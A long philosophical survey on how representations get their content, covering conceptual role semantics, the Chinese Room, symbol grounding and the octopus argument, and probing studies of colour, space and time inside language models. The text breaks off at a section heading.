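Koons and Sachs (2022), in *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy*, point out that picturing must be connected with action to do what Sellars needs, but that he describes it in terms that seem static. Sachs's interpretation of picturing as a feedback cycle, in which an animal uses its map to act and the results change the map, seems a natural solution. Without such a cycle, a picture would no more represent something than the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade do.

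### Conceptual role semantics

Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed the idea of roles into *conceptual role semantics* in the 1980s. On this theory, the content of a state depends on the part it plays in thinking, including the inferences that lead to it and follow from it. Philosophers disagree about whether this role extends beyond the thinker to things in the world.

Suppose two internally identical robots, with the same grid, are in identical rooms in different cities. If only internal roles matter, their states have the same content. But if someone moves a bookcase in one room, only the grid of the robot in that room becomes inaccurate, which is hard to explain if both grids represent the same thing. Harman therefore included the world in a state's role, so that each robot's cells have a role in dealing with the tiles in its own room. A theory that counts only internal roles also faces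 Newman's problem, because a network of inferences is a structure that could match many things.

Block instead used two components: an internal role, which explains why the two robots behave alike, and a causal component, which determines which room each grid refers to. The two components also explain why someone who doesn't know that Hesperus is Phosphorus can draw different conclusions from a thought about Hesperus and a thought about Phosphorus. The thoughts have the same referent but different roles.

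However, the two-component theory doesn't specify how the components have to fit together. Imagine a mental state that only horses cause, but that makes the person who has it expect barking and look for a leash. It has the causal connections of a thought about horses and the role of a thought about dogs. We could call it a thought about horses that involves many false beliefs, or a thought about dogs that the wrong animals trigger, and the theory gives us no reason to prefer either description.

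### Maps that guide action

Gładziejewski, in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, proposes a two-factor theory that does require the factors to be connected. He argues against the view that a state is a representation simply because it guides action. He imagines three people who have to get from A to B in a city they don't know. One follows a local, another follows a trail of little red balls that happens to lead to B, and the third uses a map. Something guides each of them, but only the third uses a representation, because her success depends, and not by accident, on whether the map's structure matches the city's.

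Gładziejewski's two factors are guidance of action and structural similarity, and he doesn't think a causal correlation could replace the similarity. The frog's visual signal correlates with flies and guides its tongue, but he argues that we can explain the snapping as a reflex, without mentioning representation. Defenders of the frog point out that after brain surgery, its nerves can regrow so that it snaps at the mirror image of the fly's position, which suggests that the signal isn't tied to one response. Gładziejewski replies that a light switch can also be rewired, and it doesn't represent anything.

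This would mean that Millikan and Neander were arguing about the content of a state that has none. On this view, when the frog snaps at a pellet, its action fails, but nothing has misrepresented the pellet. The argument does show that calling a detector a representation adds little to a causal explanation if the detector merely triggers a response. It is less clear that we should reserve the word for maps, since the frog's signal still has a function it can fail to perform, and Shea accepts such simple cases as representations.

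Gładziejewski also distinguishes his question of what makes something function as a representation at all from Block's question of what determines its content. Gładziejewski's condition still leaves a role for causal ties. A map that fits two identical cities equally well can guide a traveller only in the city where she is walking. Her walking there, rather than the map's fit, connects the map to that city.

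### Reference from causes, predication from structure

*The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems* (Collins 2009) gives causal links and structure separate roles, much as the robot example suggests. A state can be true or false only if it picks something out and attributes a property to it. On Collins's theory, causal history determines what the state picks out, and structure determines the property. He links causation to reference because both run in one direction and involve particular things. A structure can match many things, just as the predicate "red" applies to both tomatoes and buses, so Collins regards the abundance of structural matches as an advantage for a theory of predication.

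Collins illustrates his theory with experiments in which macaques compared the frequencies of two vibrations and received juice for correct answers. To simplify, suppose that a group of neurons fires faster for higher frequencies, and that a vibration of 20 cycles per second makes them fire at the rate that corresponds to 24. On his theory, the firing is about that vibration because the vibration caused it, but the firing is false because it attributes the wrong frequency to the vibration.

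The same applies to an animal that mistakes a horse for a dog at dusk. Its state is about the horse, because the horse caused it, but represents the horse as a dog. This solution is attractive because it allows for error while accepting that a state can refer to whatever actually caused it. It also avoids probabilities, which Collins thinks depend on the possibilities that people consider relevant.

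But the disjunction problem returns when we ask why the state represents the horse as a dog, which is false, and not as a dog-or-horse-at-dusk, which would be true. Collins answers that the state's biological function selects one of the many available mappings, so his theory needs teleosemantics as a third component and faces the disputes about what functions are. He also uses functions to address the distance problem, which is to explain why the state represents the horse and not the image on the retina, when both are part of its causal history. He suggests that structure may not survive at every link in the causal chain, and that functions can settle the remaining cases, but he admits that this is only the outline of a solution.

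Thinking about absent things is harder to explain. Suppose a low battery switches on the robot's cell for the tile with the charger. If the cell refers to whatever caused its present activation, it refers to the battery rather than the tile. Collins instead says that states that direct action refer to what they bring about. But the robot may consider a route and reject it, and then the state brings about nothing. A lasting link, such as the one between a cell and a tag, seems better suited to planning than a link that depends on what caused each activation.

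### Moisl's network

Moisl (2023), in *Intrinsic Lexical Intentionality and the Mathematics of Homomorphism*, appears to explain intentionality without causal links. He accepts Searle's claim that computer programs have only derived intentionality, and asks how a brain, or a mechanism like one, could have original intentionality. He attributes it to a structural similarity between the system's inputs and its internal states.

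Moisl tested whether a neural network would preserve this structure, using pictures of the 26 letters of the alphabet, each a 12 by 12 grid of black and white pixels. The network had to reproduce each picture after passing it through a *hidden layer*, a layer of units between input and output. Moisl calculated the distance between every pair of pictures, treating each as a list of 144 numbers, and the distance between the hidden layer's activations for the same pair. He then measured how strongly the two sets of distances correlated, for hidden layers of 1 to 200 units. The correlation was strong with about 25 units or more and levelled off between 0.90 and 0.95, so letters that looked alike tended to produce similar activations.

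It is hard to know how much of this is due to training, because random connections also tend to preserve distances roughly when there are enough hidden units. A comparison with an untrained network would help. Moisl's mathematical argument begins from the fact that linear functions are homomorphisms, but in general these functions preserve sums and multiples, not distances. He acknowledges that his experiments with more complicated, nonlinear networks are not a proof.

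Even if the activations perfectly preserved the distances between the letters, that would not be enough to determine what they represent. If we flip all 26 pictures from left to right, the distance between any two letters stays the same, because the pixels in both move in the same way. The activations therefore match the mirror-image alphabet as well as the ordinary one. Swapping black and white doesn't change the distances either. If the activations represent ordinary black letters, it must be because those letters were the network's inputs.

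Moisl's full proposal seems to accept this. He says that the system causally generates its representations from its input, and that the representations affect what the system does. In *Original intentionality and linguistic meaning*, he describes the tradition he follows as also holding that interaction with the world causes mental representations, and that they are meaningful because they connect the mind with the world. His proposal is therefore best understood as combining structure with input and output, even though he sums it up as structural similarity. The distance problem also arises in the experiment, because the inputs were computer files. The activations might represent letters or only patterns of pixels.

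### How many ties, and of what kind

The number of ties a system needs depends on how symmetrical its structure is. If the robot's first tag had been under a tile next to a corner, one tag would have been enough, because every rotation or reflection of the room moves that tile. If a partition separated one corner tile from one of its neighbours, and the grid had a matching missing link, the cells could be paired with the tiles in only one way, even without tags. But that would only settle which cell went with which tile in a given room. If there were two such rooms, the grid would still need a tie to one of them to determine which room it was about.

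Causal links seem to matter even if a rich structure rarely fits more than one thing. A detailed street map of Lima, for example, probably fits no other city, but that depends on comparing only streets and distances, and something about how people use the map has to justify this restriction. Now suppose a careless surveyor draws a map of Alton, and the errors happen to make it fit Burford street for street, though the surveyor has never been there. Most people would call this a bad map of Alton, not a perfect map of Burford, so the causal connection with Alton seems to take priority over the better match.

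Presumably, the grid can get only so much of the room's structure wrong and still represent the room. If a fault reconnected all of the robot's cells at random, the tags would still switch on two of them, but it would be strange to say that the grid represented the room in great detail and got nearly everything wrong. Collins distinguishes representing something falsely from failing to represent it, and the scrambled grid looks more like a failure to represent. Nobody has shown exactly how much of the structure must be right.

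It is also unclear how direct the causal link has to be. Suppose a second robot has never entered the room but copies the grid from the first. The copy still seems to be about the room, just as someone who has only read about Lima can have beliefs about it. Causal theories of names in the tradition of Saul Kripke use similar chains, in which speakers pass on a name that others first gave to a person or place. *Understanding AI* (2024) applies this idea to language models, arguing that they have *indirect causal grounding* because the causal chain from the world to the model passes through human language instead of perception. The argument also depends on structure, because it includes the claim that the models' success would be mysterious if they had not developed internal models of the world.

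The copied grid suggests that an indirect causal link doesn't by itself rule out representation, since a different room would have led to a different copy. But a longer causal chain contains more things that a state could represent, so the copy might be about the first robot's grid instead of the room. If the second robot uses its copy to cross the room, that gives us a reason to say the copy is about the room.

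The hardest cases are those in which the input comes from one thing and the output is directed at another. A visitor to Burford picks up an accurate map of Alton by mistake and gets lost. The error is in the visitor's belief about which town the map shows. But suppose someone moves our robot overnight to a room with tags in the same places and a partition that the old room didn't have. In the morning it runs into the partition. Unlike the visitor, the robot has no separate belief about which room its grid maps, so we can't locate the error in such a belief.

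We could describe the grid as still accurate about the old room but used in the wrong place, or as misrepresenting the new room, whose tags now switch on its cells. Collins's rule about actual causes favours the new room, while a theory based on how the robot acquired the grid favours the old one, at least until the robot has made some corrections. Both descriptions predict the same collision, and there may be no exact moment at which the grid stops being about the old room. This vagueness seems tolerable, because once the robot has learnt its way around the partition, both its sensors and its actions connect the grid with the new room.

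## The argument that symbol processing cannot reach the world

The robot that someone moved overnight can come to represent its new room because its sensors and wheels connect its grid to that room. John Searle thought such connections could not give a computer program any intentionality of its own. Two later arguments, by the psychologist Stevan Harnad and by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, make narrower claims and are more open to the possibility of fixing the problem.

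### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980) wrote *Minds, brains, and programs* in response to programs that answer questions about stories. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. A program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although that isn't stated in the story. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understands the story and explains how people understand stories. Searle called this view *strong AI*. He had no objection to *weak AI*, the use of computers only as tools for studying the mind.

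Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with several batches of Chinese writing, which he can't even tell apart from meaningless squiggles. A set of rules in English tells him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. We can set out the argument like this:

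1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program by following the rules.
3. He doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

The argument doesn't depend on which program is running, so Searle concludes that no program is sufficient by itself for intentionality. He says the symbols in a computer have "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that the program processes them by their shapes and they have no meaning for the computer. Any intentionality a computer appears to have is derived, because it belongs to the people who program and use the computer.

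Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines. He also accepts that an artificial nervous system similar enough to ours would think. In his view, a machine needs causal powers equal to the brain's to think, and running a program doesn't guarantee those powers, because the same program can run on almost anything.

Searle applied this argument to simulated brains as well. He imagined the man in the room operating a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and turning the valves in the right order. Searle says neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. For neural networks he proposed a "Chinese gym", which *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) describes as a crowd of people who manipulate symbols by rules. He argued that neither the people nor the gym would learn what the symbols mean. His argument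 therefore covers language models, even though they are neural networks and nobody wrote their rules by hand.

### The systems reply

Many critics reject the first premise. They suggest that the man is only one part of the system that runs the program, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, so if he doesn't understand Chinese, neither does the system.

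This last step is questionable. Your visual system uses small differences between the images in your two eyes to judge how far away a cup is, and you may know nothing about those differences. If a part of you can represent something you know nothing about, the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle what a system inside him represents.

Searle also objects that defenders have no independent reason to say that the system understands. They can cite only its input, its output and a program between them, and under some description his stomach has those too. This resembles the problem of the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, and Shea's exploitation requirement is one way to exclude such cases.

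Searle makes a better point by comparing the part of the man that handles English, which knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, with the part that handles Chinese, which knows only that one squiggle follows another. Nothing in the room connects the Chinese word with hamburgers, and memorising the rules doesn't change that.

### Cameras and arms

The robot reply proposes connecting the computer to the world by putting it inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can see a hamburger and pick it up. Searle notes that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough, since the reply adds causal relations with the outside world. He then imagines himself inside the robot, unaware that some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and that some he hands out move the arms. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try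 to solve?* (2025) describes what the added sense organs supply as "just more Chinese".

The man doesn't know what his symbols are connected to, but a place cell in a rat's brain can represent a corner of the arena without knowing which corner makes it fire. On theories that explain content by causes and functions, a symbol's content depends on what triggers it and what it makes the whole robot do. Suppose one symbol usually arrives when a hamburger is in front of the camera, the man's response makes the robot's arm deliver the hamburger to a customer, and the robot learnt this routine because customers rewarded it. If a plastic hamburger on display now sets off the same routine, the robot has made a mistake. The symbol has a tie to hamburgers that it lacked in the original room, whatever the man believes about it.

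Searle would say that the robot is only moving about as a result of its wiring and its program. He compares such cases to thermostats and asserts, explicitly without argument, that any theory on which thermostats have beliefs is false. Even if he is right about thermostats, that leaves open what the robot lacks. The man's ignorance doesn't explain it, and Searle later turned to consciousness for an explanation.

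The robot reply doesn't refute Searle's official conclusion, that a program isn't enough *by itself* for intentionality. Anyone who thinks that causal ties help to fix content should accept that conclusion, because identical robots running the same program in different cities can have states about different rooms. The dispute is over whether a program with the right causal ties would be enough. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* similarly treats the Chinese room as posing the task of explaining how a system could understand Chinese when its central symbol manipulator doesn't.

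Cameras and arms can therefore supply the missing connection to the world, but attaching them doesn't guarantee it. If the camera's images went into a file that nothing used, or if the program couldn't distinguish hamburgers from hats, the robot would have received little more than extra symbols.

### Harnad's dictionary

A decade after Searle's paper, Harnad asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* how symbols could have a meaning that is intrinsic to the system and not "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He defines a symbol system as a set of arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, together with explicit rules for combining them. The rules depend only on the tokens' shapes, and people can interpret the whole system systematically. A thermostat is not a symbol system because, although we could describe it as following a rule about when to turn on the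 furnace, nothing inside it states that rule.

Harnad asks us to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Looking up one string of meaningless marks leads only to other strings of meaningless marks. Learning Chinese as a second language in this way would be difficult. People who decipher ancient languages manage something similar, but they already speak a language and know a lot about the world. Harnad thinks that learning Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary would be impossible, and that a purely symbolic program is in this position. His argument runs roughly as follows:

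1. In a purely symbolic system, symbols have links only to other symbols.
2. Such links can pass meaning from one symbol to another but can't create it.
3. Apart from those links, the symbols get meaning only from people who interpret them.
4. So no symbol in the system has intrinsic meaning.

Harnad denies that the symbols have what other philosophers call original intentionality. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, points out that his criticism applies only to symbolic AI, while Searle's also covers neural networks. For Harnad, neural networks aren't symbol systems, because their patterns of connections don't combine according to a syntax that we can interpret systematically. However, a network that learns only from text also connects words to other words, so Millière and Buckner think that language models face a version of his problem.

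Someone who favours structural similarity might dispute the second premise, since a dictionary contains a lot of structure. But Harnad seems to be right that links between symbols are not enough on their own, since the links in the robot's grid left open which of two identical rooms it was about. The grid also shows that not every symbol needs its own tie to the world, because most of its cells had no tag.

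### Symbols built on sensing

Harnad's remedy also ties only some of the symbols directly to the world. He objects to the standard answer, that a symbol system acquires meaning once we connect it to the world "in the right way", because finding the right way is almost the whole problem of explaining cognition. He proposes to build symbols from the bottom up, on two kinds of representation that aren't symbols, because he thinks it would be a mistake to build the symbolic part first and plug in a camera afterwards.

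*Iconic representations* are internal copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. By comparing these copies, a system can tell two horses apart and judge how similar they are. But the icons of horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another, so icons alone can't determine which animals are horses. *Categorical representations* keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything they might be confused with. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn these features by naming examples and receiving corrections. The word "horse" then names this category.

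New symbols can now inherit their grounding:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who has learnt to recognise horses and stripes could use this description to identify the first zebra they saw.

For Harnad, an icon of a horse doesn't mean "horse" any more than a camera image does. Even the name "horse" is only a learned response until the system can combine it with other names into propositions. He proposes testing whether the finished system satisfies the definition of a symbol system and whether it can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He adds that passing both tests wouldn't guarantee subjective meaning.

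This theory also combines causal links with structure, so it has some of the difficulties of each. Fodor's objection to Dretske's learning period applies here too, for example if the network's training included no mules in poor light. Harnad admits that the learnt features resolve such confusions only provisionally. The symbol "&" doesn't stand for anything visible, so it must get its meaning from its role in combining other symbols. It is also hard to see how one would build "justice" from things one can learn to recognise by sight.

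### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, direct the argument at models that learn from text. They imagine an octopus that listens in on an undersea cable while two people on land exchange messages. It learns to use their words correctly, but never encounters the things they talk about. If it suddenly had to find a coconut, knowing which words tend to occur with "coconut" wouldn't help, because it doesn't know what those words refer to either. The argument is roughly this:

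1. The octopus receives only the form of the messages.
2. Knowing what "coconut" means requires a connection between the word and coconuts.
3. The form of the messages doesn't provide that connection.
4. So the octopus can't learn what "coconut" means from the messages.

Bender and Koller conclude that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". Their argument depends on the system's training data, regardless of its materials or design, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that also trains on photographs. Searle, however, would treat the photographs as more symbols.

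The octopus has an advantage over a language model because it already knows about water, rocks and food. Like Harnad's second-language learner, it might work out some of the words, as people do when they decipher ancient texts. A model that starts with random weights and sees only text is more like the first-language learner. The third premise is therefore more plausible for the model than for the octopus, unless a learner can get more from the structure of text than Harnad thought.

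### Meaning as relations among states

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the second premise. They point out that "justice" has no obvious referent, that there are no aphid-sized accordions, and that people can reason about what a king of San Francisco would do. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" seems to depend little on what stamps look like, since a stamp could be made of glass, larger than a house or tracked entirely online. A stamp is roughly something that someone pays for and attaches to a letter so that the letter will be delivered, so the term's meaning depends on its relations to payment, letters and delivery.

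This is a version of conceptual role semantics. If it is correct, we have to examine how a language model's internal states relate to one another to tell whether it grasps meanings, and looking at its design or training data isn't enough. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text could teach a model the right relations because people's concepts helped to produce the text, just as one can develop a theory of gravity from measurements of the Moon's movements. They also cite a mathematical result that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a complicated system from a single quantity measured over time. This doesn't show that text contains enough information about human concepts, but it makes deciding the matter by intuition risky.

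They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and they accept that the octopus lacks some of the role of "coconut". They compare the octopus to people who didn't yet know that water was H₂O. Those people couldn't have picked out water by its chemical composition, but their word for it wasn't meaningless.

However, people before modern chemistry could drink water and wash in it. Most of Piantadosi and Hill's examples show that a single word can be meaningful without a referent or a direct tie to one. Combining concepts could explain thoughts about a king of San Francisco, as it could for unicorns. It doesn't follow that a whole system of concepts could do without any ties to the world. Piantadosi and Hill also say that the right relations let you determine reference, which Newman and Putnam gave reasons to doubt.

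Millière and Buckner raise further problems for this view. Revising one part of the network threatens to change every meaning in it. Ned Block questioned whether a conceptual role is a kind of content or only helps to determine content. His original version of the theory also included roles that run from sensory input to behaviour, which a language model doesn't have in any straightforward sense. Piantadosi and Hill have a good case that models could learn how concepts relate to one another, but their account needs something more to explain why those concepts are about stamps and coconuts.

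### Whether models borrow their grounding

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. The people who wrote the training text connected their words to the world through perception, action and participation in a community that holds speakers responsible for what they say. A model can use the patterns this leaves in the text without having any such connections itself. On this view, it learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" without learning that the sentence is true.

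They express this with a diagram of two routes from a person's question to an answer. On the human route, the person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. Let h be the person's situation, including their question and background knowledge. The model's answer is sound if:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here P_AI(h) is the set of claims that the person reads in the model's output, and P_human(h) is the set that a suitably idealised person could draw from reliable texts. Suppose you ask a model about Lima, and it prints that Lima is on the coast and is the capital of Chile. The second claim isn't in P_human(h), so it counts as a hallucination. The test is whether the texts support a claim, so a lucky guess could be true and still be a hallucination. Only the human side of the diagram has an arrow for direct experience of the world.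 On the model's side, even the step from its output to a claim about Lima is an interpretation by the user.

The formula clearly defines one kind of error, but the diagram doesn't prove that models lack grounding, because giving only humans the arrow for experience was a decision. Floridi and colleagues defend that decision by saying that a camera image is a representation people make with devices, and that a robot processes sensor data instead of experiencing the world as a person does.

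This seems right about a photograph with a caption. It is less convincing about a robot's live camera, because a cup on the table causes the camera's signals without anyone having to describe the cup first. Human brains also receive signals from the eyes, so processing signals can't be enough to show that a robot lacks grounding. If the difference is that people have conscious experience or take responsibility for what they say, that isn't a difference in causal ties and needs a separate argument. Floridi and colleagues accept that it remains contentious whether some future system could have enough contact with the world to count as grounded.

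The idea of borrowed grounding is more persuasive for text-only models, but people also borrow grounding. Someone who has never been to Peru relies on other people's words for almost everything they believe about Lima. But they have first-hand experience of cities and coasts, just as Harnad's zebra-spotter has seen horses and stripes, while a text-only model has no first-hand experience to build on. The contrast between solving and circumventing doesn't settle whether the model's borrowed words can still refer through the causal chains behind the text, because that is a question about causes.

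### Five standard positions

Researchers disagree widely about this argument. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the published views into five positions. He distinguishes *inferential* semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from *referential* semantics, which concerns relations between words and the world or some representation of it.

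| Position | Defenders, according to Søgaard | Criterion it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Language models have only syntax | Searle; Bender and Koller | Bender and Koller require a tie to the world that text doesn't provide; Searle thinks neither structure nor such ties would be enough |
| They have inferential semantics only | Piantadosi and Hill; William Rapaport | Structure among the model's own states, with no need for it to match the world |
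| They also have reference, through their internal models of the world | Søgaard in earlier work; Ellie Pavlick | Structural similarity |
| They also have reference, through chains of communication | Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen; Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever | The input half of input-output grounding: a causal history that runs through human language |
| Only chatbots trained on human feedback can have reference | Patrick Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière | Both halves of input-output grounding, since people respond to what the model produces and the model changes as a result |

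Søgaard suspects that defenders of the first position really hold the second. Models draw too many correct inferences to have memorised them all, so he thinks they must have some internal model of how things are related, and he treats having such a model as the test for inferential semantics. Searle would reject this test because the rules in his room could include a complete diagram of how restaurants, hamburgers and payment are related, labelled in Chinese, and he would still not know what any of it was about.

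Søgaard supports the third position with evidence that the vector spaces of language models match independent representations of the world. He objects to the fifth by imagining a model so good at conversation that the feedback stage leaves its weights unchanged. On the fifth position, the resulting chatbot and its copies would refer to things, but the original model and its copies would not, even though they would all be identical. Søgaard finds this absurd, but defenders of historical theories of content may not be troubled by it, since they already accept something similar about Davidson and Swampman. Søgaard prefers a sixth position, on which both language models and chatbots can refer, and internal structure and external causes both contribute to reference. He suggests that structure more naturally fixes the meaning of a colour word, while a chain of communication more naturally fixes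 the reference of a name.

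## Structural correspondences found inside AI models

If structure can fix the meaning of a colour word, as Søgaard suggests, then a language model's internal states for "red", "orange" and "blue" should be related to one another roughly as the colours are. Williams describes an early result of this kind from 2013, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from a model's vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". Researchers have since compared models' activations with colours, cities and dates, and with the activations of other models that learnt from images.

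### Comparing two tables of distances

One method, *representational similarity analysis*, comes from neuroscience. It doesn't compare vectors with colours directly, but compares two tables of distances. Here is an invented example with four colours, which make six pairs:

| Pair | Difference that people perceive | Distance between the model's vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 3 | 0.20 |
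| Orange and yellow | 4 | 0.35 |
| Red and yellow | 6 | 0.30 |
| Red and blue | 8 | 0.50 |
| Orange and blue | 9 | 0.70 |
| Yellow and blue | 10 | 0.60 |

The two columns use different units, so we look only at the order. For any two rows, we ask whether the columns agree about which pair of colours is further apart. There are 15 ways to choose two rows. The columns agree on 13 of them and disagree on two, so the rank correlation known as Kendall's τ is:

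τ = (13 − 2) / 15 = 0.73

A τ of 1 means the order is the same in both columns, and unrelated columns give about 0 on average. To check that a score isn't due to chance, researchers shuffle the items and recalculate τ. If we swap the vectors for "red" and "blue" in our example, τ falls to −0.6. Four colours can be paired with four vectors in only 24 ways, so a convincing test needs more colours.

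This test is much harder to pass than Newman's because the researchers choose the relations and the pairing before they see the result. They take the pairing from English, though, where "red" already refers to red. A high score therefore shows that the model's states are arranged like the colours under our pairing, but leaves open what would make that pairing the right one for the model.

### Colour words

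Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues applied the method to three models trained only on text: BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA (*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, 2021). They represented colours in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two points approximates how different the colours look to people. In an existing dataset, 51 people had named 330 colour chips. The researchers took the 18 most common colour terms and gave each a position by averaging the positions of the chips that people had called by that name. To get the models' vectors, they put every term into the same set of simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged each term's activations.

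The match was statistically significant but modest. In their best layers, BERT reached a τ of 0.24 and ELECTRA 0.23. A τ of 0.24 means that the two tables agree on about 62% of comparisons, when chance would give 50%. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the correlations were no longer significant. RoBERTa reached 0.33 when given single colour words without a sentence, but scores in that condition varied a lot between layers. Larger models did better, with τ rising from 0.08 in the smallest version of BERT to 0.24 in the largest. In a preliminary test, models also trained on images or video did about as well as the text-only ones.

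The models mainly got the broad groups of colours right. In both BERT and the colour space, the nearest neighbours of violet included purple, lavender and pink, and the furthest colours included olive and black. The order within such groups didn't match consistently. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research on colour as evidence that language models meet the structural condition on representation. They may be right if any significant match is enough, but a street map whose distances matched the city's this poorly would be little use for planning a walk.

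### Why probes need controls

Abdou and colleagues found a stronger match with a linear probe. Such a probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. To predict a city's latitude from an activation with *n* numbers, for example, it calculates:

latitude ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

plus a constant. Training finds the weights that work best on a set of examples. The danger is that the probe learns the feature itself instead of finding it in the model. Suppose each activation contains 5,000 numbers and we train the probe on 1,000 cities. There will almost always be weights that fit the 1,000 latitudes perfectly, and there would be even if we had drawn the latitudes from a hat. This is Newman's trick again, because we would be building the correspondence to fit.

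Researchers therefore test a probe on examples it didn't see during training. They can also train it on scrambled labels to measure how much it can learn by memorizing. Abdou and colleagues randomly shuffled the colour coordinates among the chips and subtracted the probe's score on the scrambled data from its score on the real data. The difference, called *selectivity*, was 0.76 for BERT, so the probe explained 76 percentage points more of the variation in the real colours than in the scrambled ones.

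The probe can succeed where the distances match poorly because it uses only a small part of the vector. A model's vector for "red" also encodes information about grammar, politics and much else unrelated to how red looks, and all of it affects the distances. In this study, 30 to 40 dimensions were enough to explain about 70% of the variation in the colours.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes to try to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They fed the models names of places, people and works, as well as news headlines, and recorded the activations at the end of each name or headline. They used existing models and trained only the probes, so any geography in the models came from ordinary pretraining. Williams incorrectly describes the language models as trained on a special dataset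 of places and events.

The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. R² is the share of the variation that a probe explains in examples it wasn't trained on. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always predicting the average.

| Names | How many | What the probe predicts | R², linear probe | R², more flexible probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
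| Places in the world | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.75 | 0.74 |

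A more flexible probe, a small neural network, performed hardly better than the linear one. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the model encodes place and time along directions in its activation space, or at least that a linear probe can read them from its activations. Asking the model for a place's coordinates barely changed the probe's performance, but putting ten random tokens before the place's name reduced it.

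A high score on the world map can still be misleading. Suppose the model's only geographic information were a separate feature for each country. The probe could still score well by learning each country's coordinates during training and placing every city at its country's centre, but the layout of the countries would then be in the probe, not the model. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out of training.

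The probe tended to put a country it hadn't been trained on in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into ours. A structural theory shouldn't count the conversion against the model, because a map doesn't need lines of latitude to show which towns are near each other. But Gurnee and Tegmark admit that simpler hierarchical features, such as groupings of countries by region, could produce the same result.

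The linear probe failed most clearly on New York, where it explained only about a third of the variation. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out a whole borough, the error was 0.43, not much better than guessing. They had expected poor results because many of the places are obscure. The map inside the model seems to be most accurate for places people have written about most. Probes also did much worse on the Pythia models, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with two trillion for Llama-2.

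### Matching words with pictures

Søgaard's answer to Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment uses the same kind of correspondence. If a language model's word vectors form the same shape as a vision model's vectors for pictures of the things the words name, a system could learn a linear mapping from one to the other. The mapping would connect the word "coconut" to the visual representation of coconuts. Søgaard argues that the word would then have a referent, because the system would have connected it to something outside language.

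Eichholtz makes three objections to this proposal in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*. First, the methods for aligning the two sets of vectors introduce "semantic contamination". This could happen if people tell the system which words go with which pictures, because they then supply the reference it was supposed to discover. Second, a geometric match is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Third, the vectors lack the kind of history that many philosophers require, in which a state can be right or wrong about its referent.

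A system could avoid the contamination by finding the mapping without labelled pairs. This is possible in principle because an asymmetrical structure fits another of the same shape in only one way, as the robot's grid did once a partition broke its symmetry. In Søgaard's system, the vision model's states are also causally connected to things in front of a camera, so the words would acquire more than a geometric match. Eichholtz's point about history seems harder to answer, because aligning two finished models doesn't give either of them a task it can fail at. The approach can also work only if the shapes match closely enough for the system to find the mapping.

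### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

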